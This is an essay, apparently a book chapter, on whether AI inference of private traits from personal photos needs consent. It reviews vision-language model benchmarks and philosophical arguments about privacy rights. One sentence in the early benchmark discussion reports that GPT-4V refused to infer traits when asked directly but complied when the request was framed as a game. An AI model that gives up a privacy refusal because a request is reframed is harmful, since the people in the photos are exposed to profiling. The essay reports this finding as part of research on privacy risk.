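In *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test on ordinary pictures. They took images from Reddit, where users post under pseudonyms, and mostly avoided pictures with people in them. In one example, a model infers from a football team's logo on the wall of a student's room that the student probably comes from Wisconsin.

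The researchers labelled the images by hand for eight attributes, including the poster's sex, age, income, occupation and marital status. They recorded a label only when they could reliably infer it from the image, sometimes using a web search. Then they read the poster's last 100 comments and dropped any label that the comments contradicted. They tested how well seven models could reproduce the remaining 554 labels.

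GPT-4V, then OpenAI's main model for images, inferred 77.6% of the traits correctly. It did best on sex (94.5%) and worst on income (46.3%). For place of residence, it named at least the right country 87% of the time, but the right city or state only about 58% of the time. Its overall accuracy fell only to 76.4% when the researchers removed the few images that showed a hand, a reflection or some other part of a person. GPT-4V refused more than half the time when they asked for a trait directly, but almost never when they presented the task as a game.

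GPT-4V matched a researcher's inferences 77.6% of the time, but the test included only traits the researcher had managed to infer from the same pictures. The figure therefore does not measure how often a random photo reveals its owner's income. It is also weak evidence that people cannot foresee such inferences, since the posters could in principle have made them from their own pictures. The larger change was in time and cost, since labelling the images took about 40 hours and $1,400 at the university's pay rates, while GPT-4V processed them in five minutes for $12.

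Later benchmarks covered more traits and models. *MultiPriv* (2025) tested over 50 models on 36 attributes and attributed most of the risk to models' reasoning about what a picture contains rather than their perception of it. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) used invented social media users. Its best model scored 78 on occupation, but no model reached 6 on income.

The benchmark closest to Mara's app combines many photos of one person. For Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes*, 251 volunteers from 31 occupations each supplied ten photos and described themselves on 12 traits. The traits included health, income, social activity and Myers-Briggs type, a popular scheme that sorts people into 16 personalities by four letters. The system works through the photos in stages:

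1. A vision-language model describes each photo separately.
2. It compares the photos in groups of three, looking for links between them.
3. A language model gathers the findings, and if it cannot settle a trait it sends a question about that trait back to the vision-language model.
4. The language model decides on all 12 traits.

With Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used for both jobs, the system averaged 90.5 points out of 100. Fifty people who saw the same kind of albums and could search the web averaged 75.5 and took more than three times as long. Larger albums also revealed more. With a single good prompt and no stages, the same model scored 62.2 with five photos and 79.7 with ten.

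These scores include partial credit, so they are not percentages of correct answers. For traits on a scale, such as income, a guess near the truth earned part of the credit. For personality type, age, region and occupation, a language model rated how similar the guess was to the truth, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. If it gave 0.25 for each matching letter of a Myers-Briggs type, random guessing would score about 50 on average, which would make the system's 70 for personality much less impressive. Some volunteers also sent similar public images in place of their own, and the volunteers picked photos that hinted at their traits, whereas people don't choose the photos they keep on their phones for that purpose.

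Models have since improved, at least at working out where someone was. Jin, Li and Sun (2026), in *VeilLens*, tested several models on 500 street scenes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed within half a kilometre of the right spot 15.8% of the time, and its successor, Gemini 3 Flash, did so 41.6% of the time. On a more varied set of 200 images, Gemini 3 Flash's rate was only 14.5%, so the result depends heavily on the pictures.

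### What models infer from videos

A video also shows the order in which things happen. For *The Pervasive Blind Spot* (2025), Zhang, Li and colleagues collected 508 everyday videos that 58 people in China had already published. Models from four companies tried to infer seven traits of each video's creator, and 60 human judges did the same for ten videos each. Models and judges could both answer "unknown".

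The paper calls the models superhuman, which is true only of the videos they answered. The most striking result is 76.9% accuracy on occupation, against 29.9% for the human judges, but that model declined to name an occupation for 96.5% of the videos, so it was right about fewer than 3% of all the videos. The table gives the accuracy of two Alibaba models when they answered, with the share of videos on which they declined in brackets. The human judges always gave an answer for these five traits.

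| Trait | Human judges | Qwen-VL-Plus | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 55.7% | 38.9% (4.0%) | 53.4% (56.8%) |
| Education | 38.0% | 40.6% (5.2%) | 32.3% (74.4%) |
| Income | 22.8% | 26.3% (4.8%) | 16.0% (85.8%) |
| Occupation | 29.9% | 34.8% (8.3%) | 46.4% (69.6%) |
| Marital status | 47.6% | 33.3% (99.0%) | 88.3% (89.6%) |

Qwen-VL-Plus, which nearly always gave an answer except on marital status, did slightly better than the human judges on education, income and occupation, but much worse on age. Neither the people nor the models could tell much about income, where random guessing among the six bands would be right about 17% of the time. People who assume that strangers can't work out their salary from a clip of their weekend are usually right.

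Video can reveal some traits over time. When the researchers shuffled the frames of each video, accuracy on marital status fell from 72% to 61%, which suggests that the model had used the order of events. In one case it concluded that the maker of a video was single because no companion or relative appeared. That resembles the inference that Mara had separated, and it is just as unreliable, since many married people film alone.

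### Inferences from people's own phones

The benchmarks use pictures that researchers or volunteers selected. Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, tested what happens on real phones. They built an app called Priva-See, which requests the same access as many social media apps, and recruited 465 American adults through the research platform Prolific.

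Participants first rated how comfortable they would be giving a social media app access to their photos, calendar, contacts and location. Then they installed Priva-See and granted that access. The app collected up to 5,000 calendar entries, up to 5,000 contacts, the phone's current location and only ten photos, prioritising those likely to be revealing, such as screenshots, favourites, and pictures in folders with names like "private" or "secret". Two of Meta's openly available Llama models drew inferences, one from the photos and one from everything else. A further step picked the five inferences most likely to be sensitive, specific and accurate. Within about three minutes, each participant saw those five, rated them one by one, and then saw the reasoning behind them. Finally, they removed the app and rated their comfort with each kind of access again.

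Participants rated 48.8% of the inferences accurate and another 16.7% somewhat accurate. They rated 30.9% somewhat or extremely inaccurate and were neutral on the rest. About a quarter of the inferences concerned location and 17.4% concerned money. Smaller shares concerned medical conditions (8.5%), religion (4.5%) and sexual orientation (1.4%). Many inferences also involved the participant's family or friends. One participant learned that the system had inferred ADHD and a prescription for the drug Concerta.

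That inference came from a calendar entry celebrating two months on the drug. Photos contributed less than any other type of data. The models drew on them in 15.1% of their stated reasoning, compared with 36.3% for location, so the study's findings apply more to phones as a whole than to pictures. Photos often revealed information because they contained writing. The system read screenshots of a betting app and of the website for Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme, as well as an insurance card showing the policy number. These are visible details, like the label on Mara's medicine box, that anyone holding the phone could have read.

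The accuracy figures also need caution because participants rated the inferences themselves. They know their own lives best, but people readily accept vague statements. One inference described a homeowner in a suburb with a moderate to high income and probably dependants, which fits millions of Americans. Others applied to "you or someone close to you", which makes them more likely to be right. The researchers regard their results as a lower bound because an advertising company would have far more photos and computing power. That is plausible, but Priva-See showed only its five best candidates, and a company that kept every inference would also keep many weaker ones.

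The mistakes are also hard to foresee. A third of them were wrong assumptions about income. In another, the system linked a participant to riding from a photo of a person standing beside a horse, but the rider was the participant's daughter. People can check their photos for signs of a secret they want to keep, but they have no reason to check for signs of something that isn't true of them.

After seeing what had been inferred about them, participants became less comfortable with granting every kind of access, especially to the camera roll. The researchers' statistical model implies that, for someone with average reactions to the inferences, the odds of giving a more comfortable answer about photos fell by about two-thirds. The odds for contacts fell by about 40%, from a lower starting point. It is odd that comfort fell most for photos, which had contributed the least to the inferences. Perhaps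 participants had thought of their photos as harmless, which would support the claim that people do not foresee these inferences. But people can also become less comfortable when something they already knew becomes vivid, or report less comfort because they suspect that privacy researchers hope to hear it.

Comfort with an inference is also a poor measure of whether people expected it, because someone can enjoy a surprising inference or hate one they saw coming. Participants were comfortable with 66% of the inferences they rated accurate, but with only 27% of those they rated extremely inaccurate. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), 18 ChatGPT users judged 215 inferences about themselves drawn from their chats. On average they felt more curiosity than distress, although most found at least one inference distressing.

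Priva-See collected better evidence but does not report it. For each inference, the app asked participants whether it would surprise them if a person who looked at the data could make it, and whether it surprised them that an app could. The nearest substitute for those answers is the comments participants wrote at the end, in which 14% said they now better understood what others could infer from their data. One was surprised by the conclusions but wrote a few minutes later that "it was easy to see how they obtained the information".

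### What people expect

The most direct test of whether people can predict what AI can infer used text rather than images. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed 240 Americans short passages that an AI model could use to infer one trait of the writer. Participants rated how likely it was that each of eight traits, including age, income, location and relationship status, could be inferred. Their ratings were only slightly better than chance, although more than three-quarters of them used chatbots at least a few times a week. After learning which trait could be inferred, they tried to rewrite the passage to hide it and succeeded 28% of the time.

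These results are good evidence that people misjudge particular cases, but weaker evidence that they cannot conceive of such inferences, because the researchers gave them the list of traits. A participant who did not notice that a passage revealed the writer's home city still knew that passages can reveal this. The participants were also reading other people's words, and may know better what their own photos show.

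When people are asked in general terms, they can name many of the traits that AI systems might infer from images. In *Through Their Eyes*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people in China about what AI models can work out from videos on social media. Fourteen mentioned location, 13 mentioned age or gender, seven mentioned income, and five each mentioned occupation and education. One thought that a man who films while riding a bike with one hand must be under 25, and another thought that a video of a cat would suggest a young woman. In *Impressively Scary* (2025), a study that taught people about the vision models inside social media apps, 15 participants assumed that companies used such models to learn more about users. They had not known how fast the models run, and some found the speed invasive because they could not tell when the models were running.

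These people had the right general idea, but particular results could still surprise them. One of the 17 interviewees recalled being "dumbfounded" when a model identified the street in a photo of a pigeon. Jin and colleagues showed 25 people what a model could infer from eight example photos, six of which were about location. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their earlier awareness that AI can infer private information from photos at 4.64 on average, and their surprise at how much the location photos revealed at 4.75. Both averages are slightly above the midpoint, and answers varied widely. Ma, Sarsenbayeva and colleagues (2025), in *Raising Awareness of Location Information Vulnerabilities in Social Media Photos using LLMs*, had 19 regular posters use an app for two weeks that pointed out location clues in their photos. In interviews afterwards, participants were more aware of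 the risk and said they intended to change what they posted.

Location is the easiest trait to test because researchers can check where a photo was taken. They can also check age and occupation if volunteers supply the facts. None of these studies of photos and videos measured whether people would expect a system to infer an illness or a break-up, the conclusions that would trouble Mara most.

People find it harder to anticipate what several clues reveal together than what a single object reveals, and one experiment helps explain why. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical photo showing a patient's wristband, a clinic room number and an unusual medical device. None of these identifies the patient alone, but together they may narrow the possibilities to a few people. In the experiment, 17 annotators judged which of 22 attributes could be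 inferred from a set of images. Annotators looking at the same image agreed 94.5% of the time about sensitive facts such as medical conditions, but only 80% of the time about attributes such as occupation, lifestyle and clues to location, which become revealing in combination. If careful people looking for these clues disagree about whether they are there, someone tapping "Allow" is unlikely to spot them all.

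### Traits that experts did not know were visible

Some images contain information that specialists had not noticed in decades of examining them. Eye doctors photograph the retina to look for disease, but they could not tell a patient's sex from the picture. In 2018 Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, a team led by Google researchers, showed that a neural network could. Their paper, *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, describes a model trained on images from 284,335 patients. Given one photo from a man and one from a woman, the model identified which was which about 97% of the time. It also estimated age with an average error of 3.3 years, and predicted blood pressure and smoking less well.

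Neither a patient who had her eyes photographed in 2017 nor her doctor could have foreseen that a neural network would be able to infer her sex from the images. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues examined what such a network relies on and tested the candidate features on new images. Men's retinas tended to have longer, more branched blood vessels and a darker area around the optic nerve. The researchers then tested 26 ophthalmologists, who did no better than chance at telling men's retinas from women's but improved sharply after learning these features.

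Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that models could identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists cannot do. Given chest X-rays from one patient of a particular race and one of another, the models scored the first as more likely to be of that race between 91% and 99% of the time. The researchers tested explanations such as body mass and differences in disease, but none accounted for the result. The models could still identify race in images filtered so heavily that a person could hardly recognise them as X-rays.

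Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, later found part of the explanation. The way staff take and process an X-ray influences the model's prediction, and in the hospital datasets these practices differed somewhat between racial groups. To that extent, the prediction reflected how the hospital had produced the image, so even a patient who knew everything about her own body could not have predicted the inference.

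These discoveries show that images can carry information that nobody suspects, but not that a typical camera roll contains much of it, since few people keep retinal scans with their personal photos. The best-known claim of this kind about everyday photos concerns faces.

### Sexual orientation and personality from faces

Wang and Kosinski (2018), in *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation...*, used 35,326 pictures from an American dating site, where users state whether they are looking for men or women. An existing face-recognition network turned each face into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier learned which numbers went with which orientation. Given one photo each of a gay and a straight man, the classifier picked out the gay man 81% of the time, and it was right 71% of the time for women. Human judges were right 61% of the time for men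 and 54% for women. With five photos per person, the classifier reached 91% for men and 83% for women.

Those figures describe choices between two people, one of whom is known to be gay, and accuracy is lower when the task is to find gay people in a larger group. Wang and Kosinski worked through an example of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, with five photos each. Of the 100 men whom the classifier rated most likely to be gay, 47 were gay, so a company that labelled all 100 as gay would be wrong about 53 of them.

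Wang and Kosinski (2018) trained a classifier to infer sexual orientation from photos of faces, and linked part of their result to a theory that hormones before birth shape both the face and sexual orientation. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell (2018) disputed this in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* They surveyed 8,000 Americans about how they present themselves, and found that gay and straight people differed in how often they wore make-up or glasses, for example. In pairs of one lesbian and one straight woman, eyeshadow use alone identified the lesbian 63% of the time. Adding six more yes-or-no questions about presentation raised this to 70%, close to the classifier's 71%. They also noted that the angle of a selfie changes the apparent shape of a jaw or nose, so a network that seems to detect differences in bone structure may be detecting differences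 in how people hold their phones.

Wang and Kosinski acknowledged that grooming contributed, but replied that it could not fully explain their results, since a model that used only the outline of the face also did better than chance. They added that the threat to privacy is the same either way, because the photos people post show grooming as well as facial structure. Leuner's *A Replication Study* (2019) tested both sides' claims on 20,910 new dating photos. His network was right in 68% of cases for men and 77% for women, and deliberate changes to make-up, glasses, facial hair and head angle made little difference to its predictions, which counts against the simplest version of the grooming objection. But a model given only heavily blurred faces, with little left except brightness and colour, still reached 63% and 72%. Blurring hides the shape of features like the nose, so much of the signal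 must come from something else, such as lighting or complexion. Leuner left open how much was due to the face itself.

Which side is right matters somewhat for Mara's consent. If the signal is mostly grooming and photo style, she chose those things and can change them, and other people may already notice them. If the signal is in the structure of her face, she cannot see or hide it. In either case, she could imagine a machine trying to infer her sexual orientation, because people have long guessed at one another's from appearance.

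Her emotional stability score has weaker evidence behind it. In *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images*, Kachur, Osin and colleagues (2020) trained networks on photos from 12,447 volunteers who had completed a personality questionnaire. The predictions correlated with the questionnaire scores at about 0.24 on average. They calculated that this is enough to tell which of two people scores higher on a trait 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On this evidence, an app that ranked Mara against another user would get the order wrong roughly two times in five.

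### How far people can foresee each kind of inference

People can usually foresee that a system might infer something from the visible details in their photos. Mara could not say which details the scan would find, because nobody checks 4,000 backgrounds before tapping a button, but she could easily have thought that her photos might show something about her health. If she didn't, it was more likely because she wasn't paying attention, or because the app talked about flattering pictures, than because she couldn't have imagined it.

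The claim is stronger for inferences drawn from context. People can name the general traits, especially location, age and income, but the text experiment showed that they are poor at judging what a particular piece of material reveals. Signs of a break-up spread over hundreds of photos are harder to spot than a clue in one paragraph. Mara could imagine an app detecting that her boyfriend had gone, but she could not easily have worked out beforehand that her photos were enough to show it. The claim is stronger still for false inferences, such as a break-up inferred when the boyfriend has taken a job abroad.

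The claim is strongest for statistical correlations learned from other people's data, but even there it stops holding once people are told what kind of trait is inferred. Tinder now tells users that its scan produces insights about personality, and anyone who reads that can conceive of a personality score, whatever the method behind it. They still cannot foresee their own score, and the less accurate the method, the less their self-knowledge would help them predict it.

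## Whether sharing an image also permits what can be inferred from it

Mara could not have foreseen her emotional stability score, but that matters only if the company needed her permission to calculate it. The third premise of the argument from unforeseeability is that an inference needs its own authorisation. That premise is false if anyone who properly obtains a picture may draw any conclusions from it, because Mara would then have had nothing left to authorise once she let the app look at her photos.

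### The Inference Principle

The philosopher Jakob Mainz defends the opposite view. In *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* (2022), he argues for the Inference Principle, which holds that someone who obtains information legitimately can infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy.

In one example, Smith tells Tom over the phone that he is on dialysis in his living room, and sends pictures of himself connected to the machine. Tom, a doctor, knows that people are on dialysis only if their kidneys don't work properly, so he concludes that Smith's don't. Smith did not know that dialysis reveals this, and would rather Tom had not found out. Even so, it seems odd to say that Tom has violated his privacy. Tom's inference, like the one from Mara's medicine box, combines a picture with a fact from a textbook.

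Another example is closer to the personality score. Jones often tells his neighbour Tim technical details about his pickup truck. Tim, a data scientist, trains a model on public data and discovers that people who own that type of truck are very likely to vote Republican. He uses the model to infer, correctly, that Jones votes Republican. Jones wanted to keep his politics private and did not know that his truck could reveal them. Mainz thinks that Tim has not violated Jones's privacy either.

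The principle has the same structure as Robert Nozick's theory of property, which holds that if people start from a just distribution of goods and every later transfer is just, the result is also just. Mainz applies this reasoning to knowledge. Smith chose to send the pictures, and Tom learned about kidneys from a medical textbook and reasoned correctly from the pictures and what he had learned. If every step was legitimate, it is hard to see how his conclusion could be illegitimate. So anyone who reaches a conclusion illegitimately must have obtained some of the information behind it illegitimately. On this view, to object to the app's inference that she has epilepsy, Mara has to show that the company did something wrong in getting her photos or in learning what levetiracetam treats.

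Nozick's theory is controversial, partly because it allows great inequality. Mainz replies that unequal knowledge doesn't trouble people in the same way. Nobody thinks it unjust that Tim knows a lot about Jones while another neighbour knows nothing, and Tim's knowledge doesn't reduce what others can find out. That seems right about neighbours, but it is less convincing about a company that holds intimate conclusions about millions of people who know almost nothing about it.

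Mainz also argues that if Tom violates Smith's rights by drawing a conclusion, then merely having a thought can violate someone's rights, which most philosophers deny. A person's racist thoughts violate nobody's rights until he acts on them. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson similarly held in 1975 that people can violate a man's right to privacy by looking at him or listening to him, but not by "simply knowing something about him". Some philosophers think that thoughts can wrong people. Mainz answers that the principle would still cover Tim, because his computer made the inference and he only read the result.

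### What the person meant to reveal

In 2014 Samaritans, a charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline in the UK and Ireland, launched a web app called Radar. When a Twitter user signed up, Radar monitored the public tweets of everyone they followed and alerted the user if someone's tweets suggested that they "could be going through a tough time". It did not tell the people it monitored or ask for their consent. The charity said user privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. Within a couple of days, critics started a petition against Radar, which they said breached people's privacy. Nine days after the launch, the charity took the app offline for good.

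Rumbold and Wilson (2018) conclude in *Privacy Rights and Public Information* that analysing tweets to detect suicidal thoughts violates privacy, whereas the Inference Principle implies that Radar did not violate anyone's privacy. They argue that people can waive a right only by meaning to. A neighbour who is lent a key to water the garden may not use the swimming pool, even if the key also opens it. In the same way, someone who shares information gives up her privacy over what she meant to reveal, but not over what she did not realise it revealed. In their main example, an actress, Annabel, posts her DNA online to promote medical research, not knowing that experts can detect her rare genetic disorder from it. A researcher, Brian, detects the disorder and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson hold that he violated her right to privacy, although she had published all the data he used.

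The swimming pool example resembles Mara's case. She gave the app access to her camera roll so that it could find good pictures, and that access also let it infer information about her health.

Mainz replies that people can waive rights without meaning to. If consent is an act of communication, what someone communicates can differ from what she intends. *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, by Mainz and Lauritz Munch, gives the example of a speaker who thinks he is asking for coffee in a foreign language but is actually saying that he would like someone to paint his car. Some theories of consent would count this as permission to paint the car. But the example shows only that accidental waivers are possible. Mara's case is different because nothing on her screen meant "work out my illnesses".

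A better reply concerns the duties that Rumbold and Wilson's view would create. Suppose Tim knew about the link between trucks and voting before Jones moved in, and knows he can't help inferring how Jones votes. On their view, he should look away when Jones drives home and cover his ears when Jones talks about the truck, even though Jones wants to tell him about it. Mainz adds that someone too poor at logic to make the inference would have a duty not to take a logic course.

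Rumbold and Wilson accept part of this. They say that if Sherlock Holmes met Annabel at a party and tried to deduce her disorder from her stories, the attempt alone would infringe her privacy. But they think the duty not to make such inferences does not apply when people cannot help drawing the conclusion, as when one taste of a friend's coq au vin shows that he did not spend the summer training as a chef. Other moral considerations can also outweigh the duty, and it covers only information that the other party has reason to think the person wants to keep private. They would allow researchers to detect flu from tweets, because people who tweet about their coughs seldom mind who knows, but would not allow them to detect suicidal thoughts.

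The first of these limits doesn't help Tim, because he can avoid the conclusion by avoiding Jones. The absurdity arises because people can't choose what occurs to them. A company has more choice, because it decides what to ask its system and can set the system up to discard any medical conclusion it produces anyway. So the fingers-in-the-ears objection is strong against a duty on neighbours but weak against one on the company behind Mara's app.

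Mainz has also moved some way towards Mara's side. Munch and Mainz imagine someone who sends a friend a beach holiday photo. The friend can tell from the sender's skin that he has early skin cancer, and from his bare finger that he and his partner have probably quarrelled. They ask whether sending the photo permits the friend only to look at it or also to infer whatever it reveals. Their answer depends on who should bear the consequences of mistakes. In another example, Milton tells his friend Miriam where he went on holiday. He cannot know what she will be able to infer from this, because that depends on what else she knows. If telling her waived his rights over everything she could infer, he would bear the consequences of an error he had no reasonable way to avoid. They conclude that sharing information doesn't waive any rights people have against inferences, though they leave open whether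 people have such rights.

This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 paper, which says that someone who gives up privacy over some information also gives it up over whatever can be inferred from it. Defenders of the Inference Principle can no longer say that Mara gave her right away when she tapped "Allow", so they have to make the bolder claim that she never had one. The argument about costs also applies more strongly to companies than to friends, because Miriam cannot easily tell what Milton would mind, but a company can test its system on sample photos and ask users which results they would object to.

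### Probable and mistaken conclusions

Because Smith is on dialysis, Tom can use his medical knowledge to conclude with certainty that Smith's kidneys don't work properly. Very little can be concluded with certainty from Mara's photos, since even the medicine may not be hers. Mainz stipulates that the person draws the conclusion correctly, and many inferences from images don't meet that condition.

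The principle allows for uncertainty if the conclusion reflects it. Tim's computer infers only that Jones is "very likely" to vote Republican, which is correct even if Jones votes Democrat. But if the app detects the medicine box and stores "epilepsy" rather than "a box of epilepsy medicine in one photo, owner unknown", it has gone beyond its evidence. Nozick's standard requires every step to be legitimate, and recording a possibility about Mara as a fact is not.

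Mainz could answer that such an error doesn't violate privacy. Some theorists, following the American legal scholar William Prosser, hold that spreading a false impression of someone violates her privacy, but Mainz finds it strange that a false belief could do so. If Mara doesn't have epilepsy, the company has learned nothing private about her. She would be objecting to the inaccuracy and what others do because of it, like someone whose credit file contains a mistake that affects how lenders treat her.

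This is a good answer, but it has an awkward consequence. The system does the same thing whether the medicine is Mara's or her flatmate's, so if the inference itself wrongs her, it should do so in both cases, just as a burglar who breaks open a safe to steal a diary wrongs the owner even if the safe is empty. Munch has proposed an "inquiry account" of the right to privacy to explain how the right can be violated when no privacy is lost. *Inquiry, the Alignment Challenge, the Risk View, and the Right to Privacy* rejects this account, arguing that the puzzle is not specific to privacy because rights to other things raise it too. Whoever is right, if Mara loses matches because of an illness she does not have, her complaint must be something other than that the company discovered her secret.

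### A profile is not a thought

Tom's conclusion about Smith is in his head, so he may forget it and nobody else can look it up. The app can store its conclusion about Mara in a database, where it lasts until someone deletes it and other programs can use it. The argument that thoughts cannot violate rights covers Tom. It is attractive partly because people cannot choose their beliefs and nobody should police them, but neither reason applies to a database.

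The pickup truck example seems to answer this point, because a machine makes the inference. But Tim looks up one neighbour, once, and the example ends when he reads the result. It doesn't cover whether he may save the result, add it to a file on everyone in the street, or sell that file to a political party. The Inference Principle applies to making inferences, so it doesn't settle whether those acts are permissible.

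*Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law* explains why such a file matters. A phone number buried in an archive poses a different risk from a profile that a company keeps updating and combines with a person's contacts and location signals. The profile lets strangers learn about her easily, and it can harm her even if she discloses nothing new. But the article also notes that personal information does not cause harm merely by being in a database. Someone who objects to the record therefore has to explain what is wrong with it even before anyone uses it.

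### Whether reading a face is observation or intrusion

People read one another's faces all day, and social life would be impossible if they needed permission. The philosopher Jesper Ryberg has made a similar comparison in reply to critics of surveillance. He argues that someone who watches the street from her window does not violate the privacy of passers-by, so anyone who objects only to a security camera recording the same street must find a relevant difference in how the two operate.

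Prégent (2026), in *Emotional privacy*, considers technology that infers people's feelings from their expressions and bodies. When a friend reads someone's face, they do so as part of a conversation. The friend may be wrong and can revise the reading, and the other person can hide their feelings or explain them. A machine classifies the face without taking part in any exchange. Prégent accepts that each improvement in such a machine may be small, but argues that small improvements can add up to a different practice, as they did when mobile phones became smartphones. People lose "expressive discretion", the ability to manage how easily others can read their feelings.

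Prégent gives the example of Marie, a surgeon in the middle of a custody dispute who arrives at work outwardly calm and glad to concentrate on her patients. The hospital's emotion monitor displays "Not emotionally ready to proceed" in front of her colleagues and temporarily stops her from signing orders. Marie had formally agreed to the monitoring as part of her job, but it exposes the private trouble she wanted to keep out of the hospital. Prégent holds that consent can cover limited monitoring, for example at an airport checkpoint, but cannot by itself justify taking away people's general ability to manage what their faces reveal.

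The argument assumes emotion recognition that is perfectly accurate and works on everyone. It also assumes, with the concession that it is almost impossible to say when this happens, that such technology has already become a different practice from human face-reading. So it doesn't directly apply to the software that scores Mara's face, which is often wrong. Her app also estimates a lasting trait rather than a passing feeling, and it uses still photos, many of which she posed for. Part of the argument still applies to her, because although she can smile for the camera, she cannot adjust her expression to defeat a statistical pattern she has never heard of.

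Prégent also distinguishes a single reading of a face from a system that makes readings continuously available, and places the wrong in the system, which changes the conditions under which everyone communicates. On this account, a program that scores one selfie once could still be merely observing, as a stranger would. The system intrudes because it makes people readable however they manage their faces, even if nobody looks at the results. The argument supports restricting the building and running of such systems better than it supports requiring permission for every conclusion drawn from a face.

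### Asking for photos in order to profile people

Both of Mainz's main examples involve people who volunteer information. Smith tells Tom about the dialysis, and Jones can't stop talking about his truck. In a footnote, Mainz considers what would change if Tom had asked for the information. Suppose Tom knew what it would reveal and knew that Smith didn't, and Smith would have preferred that Tom not find out. Then "we might say" that Tom had deceived Smith to get the information, and the Inference Principle would not apply.

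A dating app is like the Tom in the footnote because it asks for the photos. Whether it deceives Mara depends on what the company knows. The company whose engineers kept quiet about the "probable epilepsy" results meets every condition in the footnote. It knew what the photos could reveal and that its users would not expect it, and it must have known that many people keep epilepsy private.

The company that knew nothing of the medical conclusions did not deceive Mara about epilepsy, but it may still have deceived her about profiling. If it wanted her photos to profile her character and habits, but told her only that it would pick the most flattering ones, it knew she was handing over more than she realised, even if it did not know which traits the system would find.

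Asking for information without explaining everything it will reveal is not always deceptive. Job interviewers ask about hobbies partly because the answers reveal things candidates don't intend to disclose, and few people would call this fraud. Candidates know they are being assessed. Mainz similarly notes in another footnote that many people now know that companies draw inferences from what they share online. But Mara can know that some companies profile people without knowing that this one does, particularly when it has given her another reason for wanting the photos.

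Tinder is closer to the interviewer, because it warns users that its insights may touch on religion and politics. A user who reads this warning cannot fairly say that Tinder concealed its interest in those topics, though she would have a better case if Tinder inferred something about her health from the scan.

The third premise is unnecessary when an app deceives people. The company obtained the photos illegitimately, so the Inference Principle does not protect it, and Mara can object to the whole scan rather than to one conclusion. The premise matters for honest companies, which say they draw conclusions about people but cannot say which ones.

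### Inferring, recording and using

Suppose an honest company's system produces the word "epilepsy" while describing Mara's selfie, uses the description to judge whether the photo would suit her profile, and then deletes it. Nobody reads the word and nothing else depends on it. It is hard to say how this wrongs her. If every inference needed its own permission, the company could barely analyse her photos, because a vision-language model cannot describe a picture without making inferences from it. The premise therefore fails if it concerns only the making of an inference.

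Deliberately searching for personal information is different from coming across it. Rumbold and Wilson describe neighbours who argue so loudly that the people next door cannot help hearing. Overhearing them is not wrong, but listening closely for the details is. A company that instructs its system to search 4,000 photos for signs of illness is doing something similar to listening closely. Mara can object to this without claiming that inferences need permission, because she allowed the company to look through her photos for something else.

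When the company saves "epilepsy" next to Mara's name, the arguments for the Inference Principle no longer help it. Unlike a thought that occurs to someone, saving the word is an action that the company chose and can undo. Even if the company reached the conclusion legitimately, keeping it is a further step. The best objection is that people also write down their thoughts about one another. If a friend notes in her diary that Mara may have epilepsy, she probably hasn't wronged Mara. But it would be different if the friend kept files on the illnesses of everyone she knew and consulted them when deciding whom to introduce to whom. The company's record is objectionable mostly because of what the company can do with it and the risk that it is false or leaks. The company still needs permission before it records the inference, because Mara cannot object to uses she never sees.

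The case for requiring permission is strongest for the use of inferred traits, and the Inference Principle doesn't rule out such a requirement. Mainz allows that Facebook may act wrongly when it infers people's politics, for instance by using the results to manipulate voters, although in Mainz's view the inference itself violates no right to privacy. Bell's *Wronging Persons Through Photographs* (2025) discusses Abigail Roberson, a teenager in Rochester, New York, who sat for a studio portrait to give to friends and family. Without her knowledge, it appeared on 25,000 advertising posters for a flour company. She had agreed to the portrait, which revealed nothing private about her, but she sued over the posters. Bell argues that people who handle or display photographs of identifiable people need their informed consent, because photographs stand for the people in them and people have a claim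 to decide how they present themselves. Mara didn't choose to present herself as an epileptic or an unstable person, but her app treats her as one when it matches her with other users.

Not every record or use needs separate permission. If Mara asks for help with her profile and the app notes that she likes hiking, that is part of what she asked for. Rumbold and Wilson's test separates the cases reasonably well, even though they apply it to inferring as well as to sharing. With that test, the premise would be that recording or using an inferred trait needs separate permission when the company has reason to think the person wants to keep the trait private. This covers epilepsy and probably the separation. It also covers false labels, since few people want a company to record an illness they don't have. The emotional stability score is harder to classify, because Rumbold and Wilson hold that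 judgements of character, such as whether someone is wise or modest, are for other people to make and are not private information. A score calculated from a questionnaire seems closer to a health measurement than to a neighbour's opinion, but that is open to dispute.

The narrower premise also explains why the doctor who notices a suspicious mole on a patient's cheek does not need her permission to suspect cancer. He would need it to share that suspicion with her insurer.

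## People whose consent is never asked

Suppose Mara reads a full description of the scan, understands that it may infer illnesses and break-ups, and agrees to all of it. She can still give permission only on her own behalf. If the app infers that her relationship ended in March, it has inferred the same about her former boyfriend, who has never opened the app. If the levetiracetam belongs to her flatmate, a more careful system might infer that the flatmate has epilepsy.

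The boyfriend and the flatmate are bystanders, people who appear in an image that someone else shared or whom a system can describe from it. Companies can also infer traits of strangers with no link to Mara or her photos, from their resemblance to people who disclosed those traits. Better explanations would help neither group, because someone else reads them and makes the choice.

### Bystanders

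Radway and colleagues used their Priva-See app to draw inferences from the phones of 465 Americans, and sorted those inferences by whom they concerned. The shares add up to more than 100% because one inference could concern several people.

| Whom the inference concerned | Share of inferences |
|---|---|
| The user | 70.3% |
| The user or someone close to them | 23.9% |
| Family or a relationship | 9.6% |
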